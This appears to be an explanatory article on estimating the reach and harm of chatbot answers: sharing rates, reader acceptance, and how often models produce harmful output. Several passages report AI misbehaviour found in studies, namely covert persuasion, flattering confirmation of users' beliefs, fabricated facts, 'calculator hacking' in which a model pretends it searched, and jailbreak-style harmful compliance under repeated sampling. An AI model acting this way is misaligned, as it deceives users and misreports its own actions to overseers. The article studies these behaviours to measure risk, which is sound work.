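A single sharing rate, s, for all answers would be misleading. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application almost always intends to send it, while someone who asks about a rash usually doesn't intend to share the answer. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied freelancers with access to an AI tool for cover letters and found that many users sent the drafts almost immediately. About 68% of those whose writing had been below the median before the tool arrived spent less than a minute on average editing a draft, compared with 51% of the better writers.

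Suppose one answer in ten is a draft with s = 0.5 and the other nine have s = 0.01. The average s is then 0.059. Using it for the homeowner's question about the roofer would overstate the chance of sharing almost sixfold. If the homeowner instead asked the chatbot to write a review of the roofer, the average would be far too low.

Errors in such drafts mostly reach other people. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI model turned those views into paragraphs. Participants could edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time, and most of those were minor. People may take more care with an email to their boss than with a paragraph for a study, but it would still be optimistic to assume that they correct most mistakes before sharing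 a draft.

The second reader can also have less warning than the first, because the answer arrives under a colleague's name and without any disclaimer the chatbot showed. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work onto the recipient, who has to verify claims that the sender never checked. One complained about polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

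To measure s properly, researchers would need to take a random sample of answers and ask each user, perhaps a week later, who else had seen or heard about the answer. A provider's logs could offer partial evidence by showing when a user pressed the share button or copied some text. But people often copy text into their own notes, and the logs would miss screenshots and spoken conversations.

### A formula for the onward audience

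Until someone does this, an evaluator has to assume values and check how much they matter. Let s be the chance that the user shares the answer, v the average number of people the user then shares it with, and R the average number of new readers that each further reader brings. The first round of sharing produces s × v readers per output. They bring s × v × R more, who bring s × v × R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total is finite:

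$$m = s v \,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{s v}{1 - R}$$

This example uses illustrative values, not measurements, of s = 0.02, v = 5 and R = 0.2. Out of 1,000 answers, users share 20, and 100 people see them. Those 100 bring 20 more readers, who bring four more, who bring about one more. The total is 125 additional readers, so m = 0.125. On these assumptions, an answer has 1.125 readers on average, including the user.

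Doubling s or v doubles m. Changes in R have little effect on m when R is small, but the effect grows as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.6 also doubles m, to 0.25, and raising it to 0.9 brings m to 1. At R = 1 or above the formula breaks down, because every round would be at least as large as the one before. The spread would then continue until no one was left who had not yet seen the answer.

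### What retweets suggest about R

Nobody seems to have measured R for chatbot answers, but researchers have measured an equivalent on Twitter. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed chains of retweets and counted how many further retweets each retweet produced. In a branching process, each share leads to a random number of further shares, with the same odds in every round.

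The average number of further retweets each retweet leads to can stand in for R, the average number of new readers each reader brings in. Suppose each retweet reaches 100 new people and one in 200 of them retweets it. Each retweet then leads to 0.5 further retweets on average. Each reader has a 1-in-200 chance of bringing in 100 new readers, so R is also 0.5.

The figure was 0.46 for 7,736 chains about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, and 0.90 for 39,547 chains of tweets from October 2010 that contained web links. With s and v unchanged, these values would give m = 0.19 and m = 1.0. In both datasets the figure stayed roughly constant over many rounds, as the formula assumes. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) also finds that branching processes may suit the early stages of Twitter cascades.

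The 0.90 figure is probably too high for a typical link, because the original sampling was more likely to pick up links that had spread widely. Both datasets also leave out tweets that nobody retweeted, just as ShareChat leaves out unshared items. This omission affects the estimates of R, which come from later rounds, less than it would affect any estimate of how often a tweet spreads at all.

Researchers are more likely to observe large chains of forwarded emails than small ones. Gleeson and colleagues cite work by Golub and Jackson, who reanalysed email chains that a standard branching process had not seemed to fit. The process fitted quite well once they allowed for this bias. The same caution applies to estimating R from screenshots that went viral.

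For private answers, R = 0.2 seems a fair guess, though only a guess. A retweet takes one tap and goes to all of a user's followers, while someone who forwards a chatbot's answer usually sends it to one or two people. People using a referendum hashtag were also probably keener than most to share what they read. But an accusation against a small-town roofer might spread more easily among neighbours than a campaign tweet does among strangers.

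### The rare answer that reaches 100,000 people

With these values, users never share 98% of outputs, and most of the rest reach a handful of people. Suppose one output in 10,000 also reaches 100,000 people, perhaps because a popular account posts a screenshot of it. This raises the mean, m, by 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10, from 0.125 to 10.125.

The median is still zero, because more than half of all outputs have no further readers even when the rare case is included. But the rare outputs now account for almost 99% of all onward exposures. An evaluator needs the mean to estimate total exposure, because the median only describes what usually happens to an answer and, in this example, gives almost no information about the mean.

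Real data show the same split between the average and the typical case. Grok's public replies averaged 3.74 reposts in the threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected, but the median reply in *Asking Grok* had none. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but a few heavily reposted replies would explain both figures. The curve that Gleeson and colleagues fitted to the referendum tweets implies that about 80% of retweets led to no further retweets, although the average was 0.46.

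Everything then depends on how rare the large cases are:

| Share of answers that reach 100,000 people | Added to the mean | Total m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10.125 |

A small study can't tell these rows apart. If the true frequency is one in 10,000, a researcher who follows 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no large case, and would then report an m of around 0.125. The researcher would need to follow about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

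One in 10,000 is much too high an estimate for the share of ordinary answers that reach 100,000 people. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day, that rate would mean 100,000 such answers and 10 billion exposures a day, more than one for every person on Earth. At one in 10 million, there would be 100 such answers a day, which is at least believable.

Harmful answers may spread more often than ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often post things on social media because they are novel or emotionally charged, and a chatbot answer that invents a crime or gives bizarre medical advice is both. A false answer about a celebrity could plausibly reach a huge audience, but one about a local roofer probably won't, because few people outside his town have heard of him.

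The people who see a viral screenshot may also be less likely to believe it, since users often post a chatbot's answer to mock it. Suppose one output in 10,000 reaches 100,000 people, and only 1% of them believe the claim. Viral cases add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 believing readers per output. Ordinary sharing produces 0.125 exposures per output, so if 80% of the people who hear the claim from a friend or colleague believe it, this route adds 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. The two routes would do equal damage to the roofer's reputation, although viral sharing produces 80 times as many exposures. An evaluator should therefore estimate exposures and the share of people who believe the claim separately for each route.

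## How strongly a private answer affects the person who reads it

The viral-screenshot example included an assumption about how many onward readers would believe the claim about the roofer, but left out the homeowner who read the answer first. The evaluator also needs a figure for the homeowner's acceptance (a).

Few experiments directly measure how strongly an answer affects each reader. Most record how far the average opinion moves on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of ten points could mean that a few readers changed sides or that everyone's opinion shifted slightly. The difference would matter to a roofer, for example, because a homeowner who becomes slightly warier may still hire them.

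### Conversations and static messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison between a chat and something like a post. Across three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model instead of having a conversation. The conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) for one model and 3.60 points (52%) for another. These figures imply a shift of about 7 points from the message and just over 10 from the conversation.

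For one of the models, the researchers contacted participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The conversations averaged nine minutes, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, and contained more information. Across the different prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that volume matters. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, writing 294 words per reply while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

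A homeowner who asks one question and reads one answer gets little of this advantage, and the average WildChat conversation was not much longer. The static message is probably the better comparison for a short factual answer, so the conversational format alone might add anywhere from nothing to about 50%.

Other experiments also suggest a small advantage or none. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect on attitudes to immigration policy, both immediately and five weeks later.

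How much an answer moves people also depends on what they already think. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments in which Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's assigned candidate rose by 2–3 points, and about a third of that rise remained a month later. The chats seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opinions moved by about 10 points. Most homeowners have no view of a particular roofer, so they should be easier to persuade than a committed Trump or Harris voter.

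### Whether false claims persuade less

There is little sign that readers resist false claims more than true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but accuracy was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and prompt. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Participants apparently responded to the amount of information and did not notice when some of it was wrong.

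The effects also extend to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects in experiments with 14,779 UK adults on actions such as signing a real petition with a name and email address. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

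### Receiving a message and accepting it

All these participants had agreed to have a conversation or read a message. Outside an experiment, a person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and Chen and colleagues estimated both steps. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations (under 1%) in which the user wrote at least two messages. If each conversation has a 5% chance of winning a vote, as the researchers assumed, the campaign would gain about one vote for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement.

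In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a working chatbot to test persuasion in everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

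The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 point, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

Quiet persuasion had a smaller effect than open conversation partly because 40% of the quiet-persuasion group never saw the subject mentioned. But even among people who did receive an argument, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The gap is therefore explained more by people being less persuaded by the arguments they saw than by people not seeing any. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much easier to ignore than a conversation about the policy itself.

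An evaluator who counts only answers that users received has already accounted for how few people talk to chatbots about politics, so lowering *a* for that reason would apply the same discount twice. An unrequested remark should get a lower *a*, because it persuades far less than an answer on the subject of the conversation.

### Wrong answers to factual questions

A claim about a criminal record is either true or false, so political opinions are a poor model for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, logic and probability that had objectively correct answers. The questions were so hard that 90 students in a trial averaged 47% accuracy, about what guessing between two options would achieve. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant.

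An assistant that had argued only for wrong answers still persuaded participants 48% of the time when they received no feedback. The rate was 21% among participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. A homeowner asking about an unfamiliar roofer is unlikely to be confident, and rarely finds out whether the answer was right.

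Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found even higher rates of acceptance. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers confidently. Shaw told PsyPost that about 80% of participants who opened the chat in the first experiment followed its incorrect advice. Ars Technica reports a figure of 73.2% across all three experiments in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

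These rates overstate how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have got the problem wrong anyway. PsyPost reports that participants without AI were right about 46% of the time, while those given faulty advice were right about 31%. The faulty advice therefore made wrong roughly 15 of every 46 answers that would have been correct, or about a third.

For the roofer, the right figure is probably between a third and 80%. The homeowner can't work out a stranger's criminal record by thinking harder, which favours the higher end of that range. But most people start out mildly assuming that a local tradesman is not a criminal, and some will keep that assumption.

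### Stated and observed checking

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who used chatbots, 29.9% said they checked the answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Almost half (47.3%) said that if a response sounds right, they don't question it further. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that people are careless. But 89.5% of users considered checking to be mostly or fully their own responsibility, so some might have exaggerated how often they do it.

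Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations in the ShareChat and WildChat conversation logs, and 28.7% of those replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The similarity to F-Secure's 29.9% is a coincidence, since F-Secure's figure is a share of people, not replies.

The observed rate could overstate or understate how often people check answers. Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user replied to it, so their data leave out a homeowner who reads about the conviction, closes the window and either calls another firm or searches court records. Checks outside the chat seem to be common, since 76.8% of the people in F-Secure's survey who check answers said they search online.

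Some of the visible checking is also weak. A user who types "are you sure?" is asking the system that made the mistake, and one in five of those who check told F-Secure that they ask the same chatbot again. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address, so a user who wants to follow up a claim often has no link to click.

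Scrutiny also varies between conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most scrutiny, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers they replied to. Many other conversations must have had far less scrutiny than average.

Checking lowers acceptance only when it exposes the error. Suppose 30% of homeowners check the claim about the roofer and 70% of those checks reveal that it is false. The number who believe it then falls by 21%, which lowers an initial acceptance of 0.7 to about 0.55.

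### Labels and disclaimers

Labelling a chatbot as AI barely changes how much it influences people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about a policy.

| What participants saw | Average shift (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

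Nearly everyone who saw only the label remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it, since 98–99% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. The description of the chatbot's aim was new information, and it halved the effect.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) similarly found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. But a false answer about a roofer is usually just a mistake, with no hidden motive to disclose.

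Courts have had to consider the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, but neither study tested it. Biswas and Lin offer indirect evidence. When an answer contained a disclaimer, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.47 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting 1.67 times as high. This is a correlation, and chatbots may add disclaimers to answers that users would doubt anyway. Even if the disclaimers caused the whole difference, they would raise the share of sceptical replies from about 29% to about 39%, and most users would still accept the answer.

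A standing notice that answers may be wrong probably does little to make a reader doubt a particular answer, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the only reader had several reasons for doubt besides the notice, including good knowledge of the subject. An evaluator shouldn't treat the notice alone as strong evidence that a reader doubted the answer.

### Readers who chose to ask

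People who ask a chatbot about a business are often about to decide whether to use it. The formula for reputational harm already accounts for this through r, the share of readers in a position to act, so an evaluator should not raise a, the term for acceptance, for the same reason. But asking can also affect acceptance.

Someone about to spend money may act on a claim without believing it. Suppose that one roofer in 100 has a fraud conviction, and that the chatbot reports a conviction for 80% of those who have one and for 2% of those who don't. Among 10,000 roofers, it would correctly accuse 80 and falsely accuse 198. A homeowner who knew these rates would conclude that an accused roofer had only a 29% chance of having a conviction. They would probably still call someone else, because a 29% risk of fraud is alarming and other roofers are easy to find.

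This reader counts towards *a* because they acted on the claim. So for claims about a business with many competitors, *a* may be higher than surveys of belief would suggest. It would be lower if switching were expensive, for instance if the roofer had already removed half the roof.

Users who are already suspicious are also more likely to believe bad news. If the homeowner had heard rumours and thought there was a 10% chance of a conviction before asking, the same answer would raise it to 82%.

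Self-selection may weaken the effect of private answers about politics. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

### No one to object

A neighbour who sees the false post about the roofer can reply that it is wrong, but nobody else is in a private chat to do that. Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had better protection than ordinary users because, if the model had deceived them, the researchers told them so and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

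The value of public correction depends on how often it happens and how well it works. In *Fact-check?*, only 3.3% of the posts that Grok had answered displayed a Community Note. Someone had already thought these posts worth questioning, so the rate for ordinary posts may well be lower.

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback reduced the wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21%, a cut of 56%. If a note reduced belief in a post by the same proportion, notes on 3.3% of posts would reduce average belief by less than 2%. This comparison is rough because the feedback was about the assistant's earlier answers, whereas a note corrects the claim itself. Popular posts may also attract more notes, and ordinary replies correct some claims too. Still, the lack of formal corrections seems to be a fairly small disadvantage of private answers.

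Attention may matter much more. A view of a post can mean half a second of scrolling, while the homeowner typed a question and waited for the reply. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a campaign video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median estimate was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about advertisements, not measurements of posts, but most of the experts expected a large drop.

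### Reasons to expect less acceptance

Homeowners may trust a friend's opinion of a roofer more than a chatbot's, because the friend might have seen the work and can be held accountable for the opinion later. But in a study by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers more often than human ones (83% of the time versus 65%). The human advisers were other participants rather than friends, and the advice concerned reasoning problems rather than someone's honesty. The result shows that people don't automatically discount advice because it comes from a machine, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot compares with a trusted friend.

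Paid participants may also be unusually easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta advertisements. Participants also have little to lose from a wrong answer. They were far more likely to override bad advice when Shaw and Nave paid them for accuracy and gave them immediate feedback. A homeowner choosing a roofer has thousands of pounds at stake but gets no immediate feedback.

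However, the experiments may understate how much an AI answer persuades an ordinary user. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Given what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found about disclosing persuasive intent, this probably made them more resistant than someone who asks an ordinary question and has no reason to be on guard.

### A working range for acceptance

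A defensible range for the effect on the reader is 0.3 to 0.8, with 0.5 as a starting value, when the answer is factual, plausible and responds to the user's own question about something unfamiliar. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, faulty advice spoiled a third of correct answers, which gives the lower end, and 80% of people followed the advice, which gives the upper end. The 48% in Jones and colleagues' experiment is close to the middle. None of these experiments used a false claim about a real business, so the range is a judgement.

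| Situation | Suggested range for a |
|---|---|
| Answer to the user's question about an unfamiliar subject | 0.3–0.8 |
| Same, but the user has recently seen the chatbot make clear mistakes | 0.1–0.3 |
| The user knows the subject well, or has to check before acting | 0–0.2 |
| Persuasive conversation about a political issue on which the user has a view | 0.02–0.2 |
| Unrequested remark in a conversation about something else | 0–0.05 |
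| The same factual claim in a post that the reader scrolls past | 0.01–0.3 |

The last row applies the experts' discounts of 1% to 60% to the starting value of 0.5. Their median of 14% gives 0.07, so one private exposure would have about seven times the effect of one ordinary view of a post. If a is 0.5 for everyone, the neighbourhood post loses the roofer ten times as many jobs as the homeowner's private answer. If the post's ten prospective customers accept the claim at a rate of only 0.07, the post loses the roofer 0.7 of a job, which is 1.4 times the half a job lost to the private answer. But people who need a roofer would probably stop and read a post about one, so the true ratio is likely to be well above 1.4 to 1, though perhaps below 10 to 1.

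Delay also lowers *a*. In the political experiments, about a third to two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. A homeowner choosing a roofer this week will act before much of the effect has faded, but someone who reads a false claim about a candidate in September may have forgotten most of it by November.

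## How many users receive the same harmful answer

A chatbot can give the same false answer to thousands of people even if none of them shares it. Each person reads the reply alone, so there is no post whose views a platform can count, but the total audience can be as large as a popular post's.

The expected number of harmful answers in a given period is N × p, where N is the number of times users ask a question that could produce the harmful answer (*relevant queries*) and p is the share of those queries that do produce it (the *harmful-answer rate*). If homeowners ask about the roofer 400 times a year and 5% of the replies mention the invented fraud conviction, 20 replies a year contain it. If users ask ten million times a year how to stop taking a common drug, a rate of 0.01% would produce 1,000 dangerous answers a year.

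Multiplying the number of queries (N) by the chance that each produces a harmful answer (p) gives the average number of harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but about 37% of days would have none. N × p also counts answers rather than people, so a user who receives two harmful answers is counted twice.

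### One victim or many

Suppose users ask a chatbot about 10,000 roofers, 100 times each, and it invents a criminal conviction in 2% of the million answers. Those 20,000 false answers could include two about every roofer, or 100 about each of 200 roofers and none about the rest.

If each false answer loses a roofer half a job, each of the 10,000 roofers in the even spread loses one job. In the concentrated case, each of the 200 roofers would lose 50 jobs, but they do only 40 a year, so they lose all 40. The total is lower in the concentrated case (8,000 jobs instead of 10,000), but 200 firms probably close.

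An evaluator who asks about 1,000 roofers once each would find about 20 false answers in either case. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to ask about each of the 20 accused roofers another 50 times. Nearly all the new answers will repeat the accusation if the errors are concentrated, but only about one in 50 will if they are spread evenly.

Repetition also matters for public knowledge. A chatbot that tells 3,000 supporters of one candidate that she has withdrawn could change a close election, whereas 3,000 unrelated falsehoods about different candidates would partly cancel out. Harm to users does not depend on whether they received the same answer, because each user harmed is a separate victim.

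Some falsehoods appear in many answers, but the harm hardly accumulates for any single victim. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for answers that could distort a user's view of reality. These distortions were most often about what another person thinks or feels, such as "he is clearly a narcissist". Thousands of users may read that sentence, each about a different man. Each man is probably described this way to only one user, though that user may be someone close to him, such as his wife.

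### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

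These scores exaggerate the repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared its scores with those of replies to unrelated requests, which are close to zero. They found that pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

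Similarity scores are a poor tool for counting harmful answers anyway. A reply that accuses the roofer of fraud and one that clears him could use nearly the same words and score as near-duplicates. It is better to label what each reply claims and count the labels, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues did with 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and dozens of others appeared a few times each. (Some replies offered several metaphors.)

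If false answers follow the same pattern, most of the misinformed users would get one version and the rest would get various others. But Schaeffer and colleagues tested metaphors, not factual claims, and time was among the least varied of their 12 topics. A model with no information about a roofer might invent a new story each time, whereas one that finds the same web page on every search and misreads it would probably repeat the mistake. The Munich publishers faced this kind of repetition when a similar false summary appeared eight days after their lawyers complained.

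Because models are similar, a homeowner who checks an answer by asking a second chatbot the same question may get the same error, and would reasonably but wrongly take it as confirmation.

### Changed wording and personal context

Users rarely type identical questions. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrased requests still produced replies with word-for-word overlaps. But Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Both results can be true, because the usual answer may stay much the same while the chance of a rare one rises, for example, from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

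An estimate of p depends on how often a rare answer occurs, which can vary with the wording of the question. Suppose 90% of homeowners ask whether the roofer is any good, and 0.1% of those questions produce the false conviction. The other 10% ask whether he has ever been in trouble with the law, and 10% of those questions produce it. The overall rate is 1.09%. An evaluator who tested only the common wording would report 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 11.

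Personalisation has a similar effect. A chatbot with memory or saved instructions adds that text to the user's question, so two people who type the same words send the model different prompts. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, which suggests that personal context would too.

Personal context can also determine which falsehood a user gets. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, chatbots most often distorted reality by emphatically agreeing with what the user already believed, and they rarely invented things outright. Such falsehoods vary with users' beliefs, so users who share a suspicion can get similar ones. For example, if many people in a town have heard the same rumour about a roofer, a flattering chatbot could confirm it to each of them who asks.

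### What a clean test leaves open

The obvious way to estimate p is to ask the model realistic questions many times and count the harmful answers. However, a test that finds no harmful answers is weaker evidence of a low p than it seems.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

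$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean test of 1,000 trials therefore allows a rate of about 0.3%. Over ten million queries, that is 30,000 harmful answers.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful answers in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
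| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The limits hold only if the evaluator draws the test questions at random from real use. An evaluator who gets a thousand harmless answers to one wording of a question still knows very little about the answers to its other wordings.

Asking each question once can also make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

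### Finding rare failures with fewer samples

Ten thousand answers per question is too expensive for most evaluators. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, which draws answers from a model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. They alter the original model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original was to write it compared with the unsafe version:

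$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h_i$$

Here k is the number of answers, $x_i$ is one of them, and $h_i$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousandth as likely to write each of those 200. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02%. A thousand answers from the original would most likely have contained no harmful ones.

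The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Claude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages, using only prompts and replies. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an enormous one, the overall rate is 0.1%, and no single stage requires finding a one-in-a-thousand event. The researchers could estimate rates with as few as 200 queries. But they generated their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary and tested for excessive length and repetition. They warn that their results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

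### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a test is too small to catch. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a particular query produces the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. A query with a probability of one in a million may never produce the behaviour in a test. Even so, the researchers can often calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

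The riskiest query in a sample of 1,000 is usually worse than the riskiest in a sample of 100. Jones and colleagues found that it gets worse in a regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

$$-\log_{10} Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten then cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.78 for the one-in-100,000 query, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A model whose one-in-1,000 query fails one time in 10,000 could therefore have a query that fails one time in 60 when 100,000 people use it.

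Tests of the forecasting method used queries that tried to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

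This forecast is useful but rough. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, and the largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users change how they ask. Forecasting the worst query is more relevant to dangerous instructions, where a single capable reader may be enough to cause harm, than to the roofer, whose loss depends on the average rate of harmful answers across all the queries about him.

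### Replaying real conversations

Developers don't need to invent questions, because they have records of what users asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each will occur. After release, the same model grades real replies, so anyone with access can compare the real rate with the forecast.

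OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least that factor between models, the replay of these conversations predicted the right direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of deliberately difficult prompts, could be compared with the replay on some of these behaviours. On those, the older tests got the direction right 54% of the time and the replay 92%.

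The replay badly underestimated some rates. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 35.2. For fabricated facts, it predicted 127 per 100,000, and the real rate was 322. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model worked about as well overall, but did worse where rates had changed a lot.

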